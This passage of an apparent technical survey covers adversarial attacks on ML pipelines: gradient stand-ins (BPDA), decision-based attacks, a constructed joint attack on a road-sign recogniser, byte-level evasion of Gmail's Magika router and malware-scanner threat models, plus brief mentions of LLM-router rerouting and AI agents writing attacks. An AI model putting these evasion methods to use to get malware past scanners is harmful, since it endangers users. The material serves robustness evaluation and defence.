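Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. PixelDefend cleans images with a generative model. For similar cleaning steps, such as JPEG compression, the identity function was a good enough substitute in the backward pass.

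Attacking random resizing required a different method, Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws. Both defences that survived used adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy by itself but only 30% when combined with thermometer encoding.

BPDA can fail if the stand-in's slopes differ too much from the real step's behaviour. It succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative model can produce.

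### A joint attack on the road-sign pipeline

The same approach suggests a stronger test for the road-sign recogniser. The attack below is a construction from these techniques, not an account of an experiment. It uses the real pipeline in every forward pass and these stand-ins in the backward pass:

| Part | Forward pass | Backward pass | What the stand-in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrabCut | computes a new mask | keeps that mask fixed | how a changed pixel alters the mask |
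| Edge operator | draws a black-and-white outline | smooth edge filter | the sudden appearance of an edge |
| Sensor outputs | labels and yes/no answers | probabilities | that only a change of answer affects the rules |
| Weighted rules | unchanged | unchanged | nothing |

With the mask fixed, the derivative of the border image is 1 for the pixels that GrabCut kept and 0 for the others.

If the edge operator marks a pixel whenever the local brightness difference d exceeds a cut-off c, a suitable smooth filter is 1/(1 + e^(−k(d − c))). Increasing k makes the filter's outline more accurate but limits the useful slope to a narrower range of d around c, with the slope almost zero elsewhere.

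The attacker then optimises the final answer's loss, which combines all the sensors. In the two-class version, with probabilities p in place of the hard outputs, the score for "stop sign" is

score = b + w∗(2p∗ − 1) + Σ wᵢpᵢ − Σ wⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

and its gradient is a weighted sum of the sensors' gradients:

∇score = 2w∗∇p∗ + Σ wᵢ∇pᵢ + Σ wⱼ∇pⱼ.

Suppose the weights are again 1 for the main network, 1.5 for the permissive octagon network and 2 for the preventative one. Brightening one pixel on the rim of a stop sign by one level raises the main network's probability by 0.002, but lowers the permissive octagon network's by 0.004 and the preventative one's by 0.003. The score changes by 2(0.002) − 1.5(0.004) − 2(0.003) = −0.008. The joint attack therefore brightens the pixel, whereas the white-box sensor attack would darken it.

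Probabilities can also cause gradient masking. When a network is 99.99% certain, a small change in its raw score, or logit, moves its probability about 2,500 times less than at 50%. The joint attack would then get almost no gradient from the most confident sensors. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how this effect made defensive distillation look robust. The success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but returned to almost 100% when attackers used the logits.

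A tester should therefore use logits here too, and drop a sensor from the sum once its output has clearly flipped, so that the attack doesn't keep using its budget on sensors it has already fooled.

With 12 signs, the tester can run the attack 11 times per image, once for each wrong answer. The choice of wrong answer determines which sensors the attack must fool. For instance, the attack only has to fool the main network and the digit network to turn a limit of 50 into a limit of 20.

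GrabCut is the most likely cause of failure, because its mask can change abruptly after a step and undo earlier progress. Averaging the gradient over the masks of several slightly noisy copies of the image might help. The attack also cannot deliberately spoil the mask, although doing so could disable several auxiliary networks at once. That would require a stand-in for GrabCut that predicts how the mask will change.

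A tester can check for these failures using Athalye and colleagues' list of signs of masked gradients. For example, an attack with an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the attack misses. The tester can also compare the joint attack with the white-box sensor attack, which left the pipeline with 71.76% accuracy at a budget of 8. A joint attack that leaves accuracy higher than this at that budget has poor stand-ins or a poor optimiser.

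### Learned stand-ins for a camera's processing

If a step has no obvious smooth equivalent, an attacker can train a neural network to imitate it. Phan, Mannan and Heide did this in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) for image signal processors, which turn a camera sensor's raw readings into a colour picture. They attacked two commercial processors, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software versions. All four passed their pictures to the same classifier, whose weights the attacker knew.

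The proxy starts with a fixed layer that fills in missing colours, because each sensor pixel records only one, and a neural network then processes the result. Phan and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the real processor's output, ran projected gradient descent through the proxy and the classifier, and gave the resulting raw images to the real processor. Unlike BPDA, this attack uses the proxy in both the forward and backward passes, so errors in both the proxy's output and its gradients affect the attack.

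The initial proxies produced pictures that looked right but often gave poor attacks. Accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate slopes. For example, x and x + 0.01 · sin(200x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between −1 and 3.

To improve the proxy's gradients, Phan and colleagues made several perturbed versions of each image they wanted to attack, recorded the real processor's output for each version and trained the proxy further on these pairs. Attacks using this "local proxy" had consistently higher success rates, but the method requires access to the real processor and extra training for the chosen images.

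Attacks that used local proxies made the classifier output a randomly chosen class in 93.5% of cases for the Movidius processor and 94.4% for the ARM one. These attacks altered the raw files of photographs taken of 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor. Images made for one commercial processor fooled the pipeline containing the other in only 28.4% or 34.3% of cases, depending on the direction. Changing the preprocessing while keeping the same classifier therefore stopped about two thirds of the attacks.

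Phan and colleagues also designed an attack that fools one camera and spares the others. It minimises a joint loss,

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)),

where δ is the perturbation, t is the wrong class that the attacker wants from the target pipeline f, and the other terms penalise any change in the predictions of the other pipelines fᵢ. The success rates on the commercial processors hardly fell, to 92.2% and 93.8%, but transfer between them dropped to below 5%.

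In a further experiment, they added the perturbation to the picture on the monitor and trained the proxy to model the lens as well. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time and transferred to a different lens less than 10% of the time.

A proxy for one step can learn much more per query than a copy of the whole pipeline. For a 32-by-32 image, a proxy for GrabCut would learn from 1,024 mask values, while a distilled copy learns from one of 12 labels. The attack could also still use the sensors' and rules' own gradients. But the attacker must be able to run the step separately and see its output. This is easy for GrabCut, which is a published algorithm, but may be impossible for a step hidden inside a commercial product. A proxy could also be inaccurate where GrabCut's masks change abruptly, because no slope is really correct there.

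Some defences include a non-differentiable step to stop white-box attackers. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, convert an image to raw sensor data and back again to remove perturbations. They convert the raw data back to colour twice, once with a neural network and once with conventional software, and take a weighted average of the results. They added the software because an attacker could compute gradients through the neural networks. But the network and the software produce similar pictures from the same raw data, so the network seems suitable as the differentiable approximation of the software that BPDA needs.

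### Searching with the final answer alone

Attackers can also search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly, without training a copy. In a decision-based attack, they need only the final label, so it doesn't matter which parts of the pipeline are differentiable.

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large perturbation and gradually reduces it:

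1. The attacker starts with an image that the system already gets wrong, such as random noise.
2. The attacker changes it in a random direction while keeping the same distance from the original image, and checks whether the answer is still wrong.
3. If it is, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and checks again.
4. The attacker keeps the new image if the answer is still wrong, and otherwise returns to the previous one.
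5. The attacker repeats this, adjusting the step sizes, until the image can't get any closer to the original.

If about half of the random moves in step 2 still give a wrong answer, the decision boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the step size is suitable. If far fewer do, the attacker takes smaller steps.

The final perturbations were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks. They were only slightly larger against a digit classifier trained with defensive distillation than against an ordinary one.

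The drawback is that the attack needs many queries. On ResNet-50, it ran the network an average of 1.2 million times per image before converging, although it reached a barely visible perturbation in far fewer runs. At 1.2 million runs per image, attacking all 3,888 road-sign test images would take about 4.7 billion runs of GrabCut and the 19 networks. Each query would be even slower against a malware scanner that runs each file in an emulator.

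Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the cost by learning from rejected moves too. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. It uses a binary search between the original and the current adversarial image to find a point very close to the decision boundary.
2. It makes B small random changes u₁ to u_B around that point and estimates the best direction from the answers.
3. It moves in that direction, halving the step size until the answer is wrong.

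The estimate in the second step is

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where δ is the size of the changes and φ is +1 for a wrong answer and −1 for a correct one. The average points towards changes that fool the system and away from those that don't. This works even though labels are flat almost everywhere, because about half of the small changes flip the label at the boundary.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the median perturbations had these lengths (ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1):

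| Queries per image | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

HopSkipJump needs more queries if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and it can get stuck at a point where no small change helps. Its supporting theory assumes a smooth decision boundary, but in the road-sign pipeline a small random change can make GrabCut's mask jump, so the estimated direction may reflect these accidental jumps. Restarting from different images would reduce this risk but multiply the number of queries.

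If the system also returns its scores for each class, an attacker can use *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). The attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, which raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks. The squares cover 5% of the image at first, or about 7 by 7 pixels in a road-sign image, and get smaller as the attack continues.

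With a budget of about 13 brightness levels, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images for three ImageNet networks. The average number of queries for a successful attack was between 31 and 197. On one of the networks, the median was 1, so the stripes alone were usually enough.

The Square Attack also showed that some apparent robustness came from masked gradients. Mądry and colleagues had trained a digit classifier to resist perturbations that change each pixel by a limited amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with perturbations limited in overall length instead. At one setting, the classifier kept 36.0% accuracy against projected gradient descent with 100 random starts, but only 2.4% against a single run of the Square Attack.

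The Square Attack would be less suited to the road-sign pipeline's final probabilities, which change only when a sensor changes its answer. It rejects any change that leaves the score the same, so it can't build up small changes that each bring a sensor closer to a different answer. An attacker who can read the sensors' own probabilities could avoid this problem by including them in the score.

### The cost of ignoring preprocessing

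Decision-based attacks don't require knowledge of a system's preprocessing, but they can work very poorly without it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) added common preprocessing steps to an ImageNet classifier and attacked the combined system. If the system shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping only selected pixels, it discards about 95% of the original pixels. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes most of the perturbation on discarded pixels.

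These are the average perturbation lengths for HopSkipJump, where smaller numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | – |
| cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| shrinking, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| shrinking, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| rounding to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

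More queries didn't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In a test with QEBA, a similar attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the version that ignored preprocessing never caught up with the one that accounted for it.

For cropping and shrinking, Sitawarin and colleagues run the attack on images already the size the network expects. They then calculate the smallest change to the full-size image that produces the same adversarial image after preprocessing. For rounding and JPEG, they choose random changes that survive the preprocessing and use a differentiable version of that preprocessing to carry the estimated gradient back to the original pixels.

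Rounding and JPEG compression made the system easier to fool than the classifier alone when the attack accounted for them. This is probably because a tiny change that pushes a value across a rounding cut-off becomes a larger change after rounding.

An attacker can also work out the preprocessing from the labels. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but receive different labels. They then guess a preprocessing step and alter both images in ways that step would remove. For example, if they guess that the system crops the edges, they change only the edges. If the guess is right, the labels stay the same; otherwise the changes reach the classifier and will probably flip at least one label, because both images are close to the decision boundary.

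On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, identifying the step took 52 queries on average for cropping and 70 for JPEG. For resizing, it took 632 if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but about 49 if the attacker considered just the typical settings. The attacker can reuse the result for every later image.

This method requires a list of candidate steps that includes the right one, so it might miss unusual custom code. Accounting for the preprocessing also helped less against some neural compression methods. For one of them, it reduced the perturbation length only from 25.1 to 15.8. In the road-sign pipeline, an attacker also can't bypass GrabCut by working directly on a masked image, because the main network reads the whole image and only the auxiliary networks read masked versions.

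Other work also shows that tests without the normal preprocessing can be misleading. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most existing defences against scaling attacks are ineffective against its decision-based attack, which takes image scaling into account. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) found that transferred attacks became weaker when the target's usual resizing and cropping were restored. The road-sign tests used images that were already 32 by 32 pixels, so a recogniser that crops and shrinks camera pictures could be harder to attack for someone who doesn't know those steps.

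### Queries that a defender can notice

Unlike gradient attacks, query attacks send the target many similar images, which can expose them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem to be building an adversarial example. It also introduces query blinding, a way for attackers to evade this kind of detection.

Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others. Debenedetti et al. (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that a service may slow down or suspend an account after it submits content the service recognises as harmful. They found that existing decision-based attacks make many such queries, so counting only the total number of queries underestimates the difficulty of an attack. Like query limits, these penalties don't stop an attacker who can run the system privately.

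Random preprocessing can interfere with the search too. Sitawarin and colleagues cite work in which a little random noise in the input impeded all the decision-based attacks of the time. But a white-box attacker can average over the noise, as in Expectation over Transformation.

### Adaptive attacks in 2025 and 2026

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the finished defence. Researchers still sometimes test image preprocessing only against attacks that ignore it. A weak attack can show that a defence fails. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (2026), six preprocessing defences failed to protect two small networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, from the one-step fast gradient sign method at any setting.

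A good result against a non-adaptive attack is much harder to interpret. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that take a screenshot as input and output where to click. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model, and from about 73% to below 17% on another. The paper states that the attack didn't account for the preprocessing and that the result therefore doesn't establish robustness to an attack that does. BPDA with the identity function defeated JPEG compression in 2018 and would be an obvious next test.

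Adaptive tests are scarce partly because each defence needs its own attack code, which AI agents may be able to write. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the source code of 75 defences and asked for adversarial images. Of the defences, 51 were research code from published papers and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. An attack counted as successful if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

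The agent worked in four stages, and the researchers counted how many of the 51 research defences it got through each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on that set:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend this to a successful many-step attack | 11 |

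When the agent could run a defence but not make it differentiable, the cause was almost always a component with no straightforward differentiable version. In one case the agent wrote its own backward pass for such a component, but the pass returned the sum of the input pixels, which gave a nonzero gradient that was useless for finding adversarial examples. Old code was another obstacle, as no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

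The agent did much better on the simplified code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences (75%), but only 13% or 17% of the research defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of the research defences. These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what AI agents can do now, because they have become much better at programming since then.

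For the road-sign recogniser, an agent would have to write backward passes for GrabCut and the edge operator, a kind of task that agents in 2025 often failed at. The tester could give the agent the stand-ins described above as a starting point and count only errors made by the original pipeline. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. A tester could run several agents and count an image as broken if any of their attacks succeeded.

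## Malware scanners attacked with different amounts of knowledge

The road-sign recogniser runs all 19 of its models on every image, but malware scanners rarely run every check on every file because that would take too long. They use fast checks to decide which files need slower ones, so an attacker who misleads a fast check may keep a slower one from running. Researchers have measured this on Gmail's attachment scanner and on OBELISK, a research scanner for Windows programs.

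### How a wrong file type can defeat a scanner

Gmail examines attachments in three steps. It first compares each file with signatures of known malware. A router then identifies the file type, and a scanner specialised in that type looks for less obvious signs of malware. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) explains that specialised scanners use too many resources to run on every file. Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files a week.

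One of Gmail's routers is Magika, a small open-source neural network from Google. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and the version that Fratantonio and colleagues describe chooses among 113 file types. Its average F1 score is 99%, and it takes about 6 milliseconds per file on one processor. They estimate that Magika sends several million files a day to Office document scanners that would otherwise have missed them. They also warn that attackers might be able to mislead it.

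A simple formula shows what a misled router does to the whole system. Let r be the share of malicious PDFs that the router sends to the PDF scanner, d₁ the share of these that the PDF scanner catches, and d₂ the share that some other scanner catches when it receives a PDF by mistake. Then

P(caught) = r · d₁ + (1 − r) · d₂.

Suppose d₁ = 0.95 and d₂ = 0.05. If the router is right 99% of the time, the system catches 94% of malicious PDFs. If an attacker makes the router wrong 90% of the time, the system catches only 14%. The PDF scanner is as good as before, and a perfect one would raise the detection rate only to 14.5%.

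In the road-sign recogniser, the octagon detectors can still contradict the main network after an attacker fools that network. A router's mistake is harder to correct because the scanner that could have found the malware never receives the file.

Routers, which choose the language model that answers each question, have a similar weakness. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found short sequences of text that make a router choose an expensive model when added to any question. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, with and without access to their internals. *RerouteGuard* (2026) lists three possible harms: higher costs, worse answers from a weaker model, and harmful answers from a model with weaker safeguards.

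### Misleading Magika with a few bytes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could mislead Magika. They had its exact weights, because Gmail was using the version Google had published. Their test set contained 1,130 files, ten of each type.

An attacker can't adjust bytes as gradually as pixels. The bytes 65 and 66 may stand for the letters A and B, and no value lies between them. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to find promising bytes, then tests replacements and keeps the one that misleads the network most. The perturbation budget is the number of bytes changed, however large each change is.

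| Attacker's access to the router | Bytes changed | Router misled |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights; the file need not still work | 5 | 90% |
| Exact weights; the file must stay valid | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute trained from another random seed | 10 | 35% |
| Many substitutes, against the defence that Gmail later adopted | 50 | 20% |

Five bytes are 0.3% of the 1,536 that Magika reads. The 13-byte result is more relevant to real attacks, but it covers only seven common formats, not all 113 types. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded on every file in those seven formats.

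These counts are useful for comparing defences, but they don't measure an attacker's effort very well. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a malware author who needs 50 changes instead of 5 can often make them.

### Retrained routers and hidden preprocessing

The simplest defence is for Gmail to retrain Magika from a different random seed and keep the new weights secret. This helped at first, as an attack made on one retrained copy misled another only 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, while an attacker with the exact weights succeeded 90% of the time with 5.

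Attackers can recover much of this loss by training more substitutes and looking for changes that mislead all of them. Even one additional substitute clearly helped, and many brought the attack close to the white-box result. Keeping the architecture secret reduced transfer further, but training substitutes with varied architectures again improved the attack.

Attacks were harder when the defender hid which bytes its model reads. Nasr and colleagues shifted the reading positions by up to a few hundred bytes. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitute models with randomly chosen positions still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who first sent test files to narrow down the positions needed fewer substitutes.

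Training that many substitutes could take a long time. Fratantonio and colleagues trained the original network for almost seven days on one graphics card, so 4,096 such runs would take about 77 years on that card. But the network was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data. If one pass were enough for a useful substitute, 100 cards could train all 4,096 in under ten days, so keeping the positions secret would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

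### One malicious PDF sent through Gmail

Nearly all these figures measure whether the attack misled Magika, not whether malware got through Gmail. The only evidence for the whole system is a single demonstration. With permission from the Gmail team, Nasr and colleagues sent an altered malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

The demonstration depended on several conditions. The researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners failed to detect, so Gmail's signatures were unlikely to stop it. They also had to mislead conventional file-type checks. The file had to arrive without its usual extension because Gmail appears to use extensions to block some files and route others. A missing extension can prevent the recipient's computer from opening a file, although Ubuntu 22 still opened this one as a PDF.

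One delivered file proves that the attack was possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed. The 90% for Magika doesn't show this either, because Gmail has other checks and a scanner for the wrong file type might still detect something suspicious.

### The defence that Gmail adopted

Nasr and colleagues first tried adversarial training, which made the router less accurate on ordinary files. Accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when they trained against attacks that changed 10 bytes, and to below 90% for 15 bytes. A loss of two percentage points would mean 2 billion more errors per 100 billion files if the test files were typical of Gmail's. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time.

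They also tried to make the published model a poor substitute for the private one. This method, similarity unpairing, trains the public model with the loss

L = L(classification) + λ · C,

where C is the similarity between the two models' gradients and λ sets its importance. The public model still learns to identify files, but its gradients point in less helpful directions for an attacker. It worked against attackers who used only the published model. Attackers who trained additional models with the same loss could largely overcome it.

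The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before passing them to the network. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. The defender trains the network on bytes scrambled with the same key. An attacker can train substitute networks with other keys, but these learn from differently scrambled data, so their weaknesses are less likely to match those of the defender's network.

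More rounds would hide the original bytes better, but they destroy the patterns that the network needs, and adding them significantly reduced accuracy. One round largely preserved accuracy and took less than a microsecond per file. Against the one-round version, an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

The defence follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since it relies on a secret key rather than a secret method. The network still has adversarial examples. An attacker with the key and weights could attack it directly, and one who can send enough queries could search for its mistakes. Even random changes can mislead the network if there are enough of them.

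According to the project page for Google's *Magika*, the network still routes files for Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) describes a newer version that recognises more than 200 file types, so the older model's figures may not apply to it.

### Three filters in a row

OBELISK, which Ponte and colleagues built, doesn't choose between specialised scanners. It passes a file through up to three increasingly expensive checks:

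1. Signatures identify known files. The scanner has 236 malware signatures and a list of 2,648 harmless Windows system files.
2. A static model, made of 1,000 boosted decision trees, estimates the probability that the file is malware from measurements of its structure and content, without running it.
3. A behaviour model, the transformer Nebula, reads a report of what the program did in an emulator.

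In the standard version, a file that the first two checks don't label goes to the emulator, unless it is on the list of harmless files. The behaviour model then makes the final decision. This is slow because most harmless files go through all three checks. The standard version averages at least 4 seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the faster versions.

In the faster versions, the static model can also classify a file as harmless. The scanner accepts the file if its estimated probability of malware is at most a threshold δ, blocks it if the probability is at least 1 − δ, and otherwise sends it to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037. A file with a probability of 0.03 goes to the emulator at the lowest value but is accepted as harmless at the highest.

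### Four attackers and a search without gradients

Ponte and colleagues define four threat models. The attacker always wants malware to pass as harmless and can change a file only in ways that keep it working. The attacker's knowledge varies:

| Threat model | Parts the attacker knows | What the attacker uses to develop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a public decision-tree model |
| 2 | signatures | the signatures and the public model |
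| 3 | static model | OBELISK's own static model |
| 4 | signatures and static model | both of these parts |

None of these attackers knows the behaviour model, which is plausible because antivirus products may keep signatures and static models on the user's computer but analyse behaviour on the company's servers. The attackers who know the static model don't know the thresholds that OBELISK applies to the model's output.

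The static model's decision trees have no useful gradient, so Ponte and colleagues used a genetic search, which needs only a model's output. The search starts with ten altered versions of a file, scores each with the known or substitute model, and makes new versions by combining and randomly changing the better ones. It repeats the last two steps for up to 500 queries.

Decision trees still make the search harder. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows*, compared trees with a support vector machine, a classifier whose output varies smoothly, so that even small improvements can guide the search. With trees, many changes have no effect on the score, so the search has to try more of them at random.

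### What the signatures contributed

The researchers ran the attacks on 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, and tested the resulting files on the complete scanner. The attacks transferred better when the attacker knew more about the scanner's parts. The researchers also calculated a worst case for each threat model, in which a file counts as missed if any of the attacks on it succeeds.

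Knowing the signatures made a particularly large difference. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attackers didn't know them, but only about 25% when they did.

The lower figure may be close to what these signatures catch without any attack. They correctly labelled about 13% of the ordinary test files. If nearly all of those correctly labelled files were malware, the signatures caught roughly 28% of the malware in the test set. The other 50 percentage points under attack would then come mostly from traces the attack left in the files.

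The 2025 study found such traces directly. Content that the attack copied from one harmless program triggered the same signature every time, although the original program did not trigger it. Much of the protection could therefore depend on a few signatures that happen to match one attack method. An attacker who used different content might avoid them without knowing they exist.

An earlier scanner also relied heavily on its signatures. In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) made 388 malicious files that evaded a decision-tree model, then tested them on a pipeline containing that model. The full pipeline detected 86% of the files, compared with 76% without behaviour analysis and 71% without signatures. But in this case, only 20 files matched a signature after the attack that they hadn't matched before, so traces of the attack can't explain most of the signatures' contribution.

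In the same test, SLIFER treated programs that crashed the emulator as harmless. Treating them as malicious would have raised detection of the attacked files from 86% to 93%, but it would also have raised false alarms on one set of ordinary files from 6.4% to 26%. The OBELISK tests leave out files that the scanner couldn't process, so they don't measure this weakness.

### An early exit helps the attacker

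To evade the standard version of OBELISK, malware has to get past all three checks. The faster versions skip the third check if the static model gives the file a low enough probability of being malware. The behaviour model then can't correct the static model's mistake, just as Gmail's PDF scanner can't examine a file it never receives.

Tests on ordinary files hardly reveal this problem. The version that was quickest to train, with the largest δ, caught about 96% of malware with about 1% false alarms. Under attack, however, this version let many files escape through the early exit, and its behaviour model stopped almost none of the attacked files that reached it. The researchers had trained that model on only the 3,373 reports about which the static model was uncertain, instead of all 67,611.

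The standard version was the most robust under almost every threat model. The faster versions did best at intermediate values of δ, so a smaller δ didn't always make them safer. A very small δ leaves more decisions to the behaviour model, which is less accurate than the static model on ordinary files.

Ponte and colleagues recommend the standard version if a delay of several seconds per file is acceptable. For a defender who can accept long training but needs quick answers, they recommend training every model on all the available data and using an intermediate δ.

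### Eight seconds per query

None of these attacks used the complete scanner's output to guide the search. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds per file, and the search would have to wait for it whenever a candidate passed the first two checks. Ponte and colleagues considered this too slow for their experiments, and note that their results are therefore an upper bound on robustness.

The delay would be less of an obstacle to a real attacker, who may need only one file that evades one product. If all 500 queries reached the emulator, searching for one evasive file would take about 68 minutes. The researchers needed results for many files and versions. Searching for 700 files would take almost 33 days on one machine, and repeating this for all 37 versions of the scanner would take more than three years. An attacker could also shorten the wait by running several searches in parallel, unless the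 scanner's owner limits or notices the queries.

Slow components are also a problem for the defender. Emulating a file takes roughly 30 times as long as measuring it for the static model, which takes about 0.26 seconds. An attacked file that passes the early checks adds this delay even if the behaviour model then catches it. Ten thousand such files would require 22.5 hours of emulation. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could deliberately overload a scanner this way.

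### How these tests compare with the three attacks

The attack with Magika's exact weights is close to a white-box sensor attack, because its gradients come from one component. The main difference is that Magika only identifies file types. The scanners after it perform the pipeline's task, which is to decide whether a file is malicious.

The attacks with retrained copies of Magika resemble the black-box sensor attack, except that the attacker has similar training data rather than the same data. OBELISK's first threat model is also a substitute attack, but the attacker knows much less because they use a public model trained on other files. In the third, the attacker has white-box access to one component, as in the white-box sensor attack, but uses a search instead of gradients. In the second and fourth, the attacker targets two parts of the pipeline at once, which none of the three attacks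 by Gürel and colleagues does.

Neither study tried a black-box pipeline attack, though OBELISK could probably be queried enough for one. Labelling 14,880 files, the number of images used to copy the road-sign pipeline, would take at most about 34 hours of emulation. That is about as many queries as 30 searches of 500 queries each, and the attacker could reuse the copy for any number of files. The copy would also be trained on the behaviour model's decisions, which the four threat models leave out. But it might reproduce them poorly if its input is only a file's contents and not what the program does when it runs.

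Other researchers have copied complete antivirus products. Rigaki and Garcia (2022) applied model stealing to both antivirus software and individual classifiers in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained substitutes that agreed with 11 real products on 97% of files on average, but they caution that a substitute with high agreement may not have learned the product's exact decision boundary.

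## What the three attacks prove about robustness

At a perturbation budget of 8, the road-sign recogniser stayed at least 71.76% accurate under all three attacks. This figure covers only the images that those attacks produced. An attacker might find more damaging images within the same budget, so this kind of test can err only by overstating robustness. Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy requires a mathematical proof, which researchers have worked out for a few related pipelines.

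### Comparing the three results

These are the results of Gürel and colleagues for a main network with ordinary training:

| Attack | Adversarial ratio | Main network correct | Pipeline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box sensor | 0.8 | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Black-box sensor | 0.2 | 67.98% | 79.53% |
| Black-box pipeline | 0.2 | 60.52% | 76.18% |

The figures for the main network are directly comparable, because the same network faced all three attacks and the adversarial ratio doesn't affect it. In the pipeline column, only the two black-box figures come from a pipeline with the same rule weights. Gürel and colleagues chose the ratio that gave the best results for each set of tests, so a pipeline with one fixed ratio would probably score lower in at least one row. The white-box attack may therefore be stronger, relative to the other two, than the pipeline column suggests.

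The pipeline's clean accuracy is the same at both ratios, probably because Gürel and colleagues measured it once and copied it into both tables. The figures also match to two decimal places for the pipelines built on their six other main networks. One of those networks gets a quarter of clean images wrong, so changing its weight should have changed at least a few of the pipeline's answers. If they copied the figures, the tables don't show how changing the ratio affected accuracy on clean images.

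Attacks built on the distilled copy did more damage than those built on the substitute trained on the original labels. But at this budget they hurt the main network more than the pipeline, so the copy may not have learned the pipeline's rules.

Adding auxiliary networks and rules can also make a system worse. The pipeline scored lower than its own main network in nine of 294 comparisons, which span the three attacks, seven main networks, four pixel budgets and ten other distortions. All nine were under black-box attacks. Four were at a budget of 32, with main networks adversarially trained for budgets of 16 or 32, and had losses of 0.85 to 2.73 points. The other five involved elastic warping and main networks trained on images with adversarial patches. In all nine, the rules overturned more correct answers than wrong ones, probably because these main networks performed fairly well under the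 disturbance while the border and content networks didn't.

An adversarially trained network can also outperform a pipeline that has an ordinary main network, even when the attacker has the trained network's own gradients. At a budget of 16, a network trained for that budget scored 55.99% by itself, while the pipeline scored 48.89%. The training lowered the network's score on clean images to 84.54%. Combining the two defences worked better in this test. With a main network trained for a budget of 32, the pipeline scored 72.02% at a budget of 16 and 91.46% on clean images.

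### The argument about gradient masking

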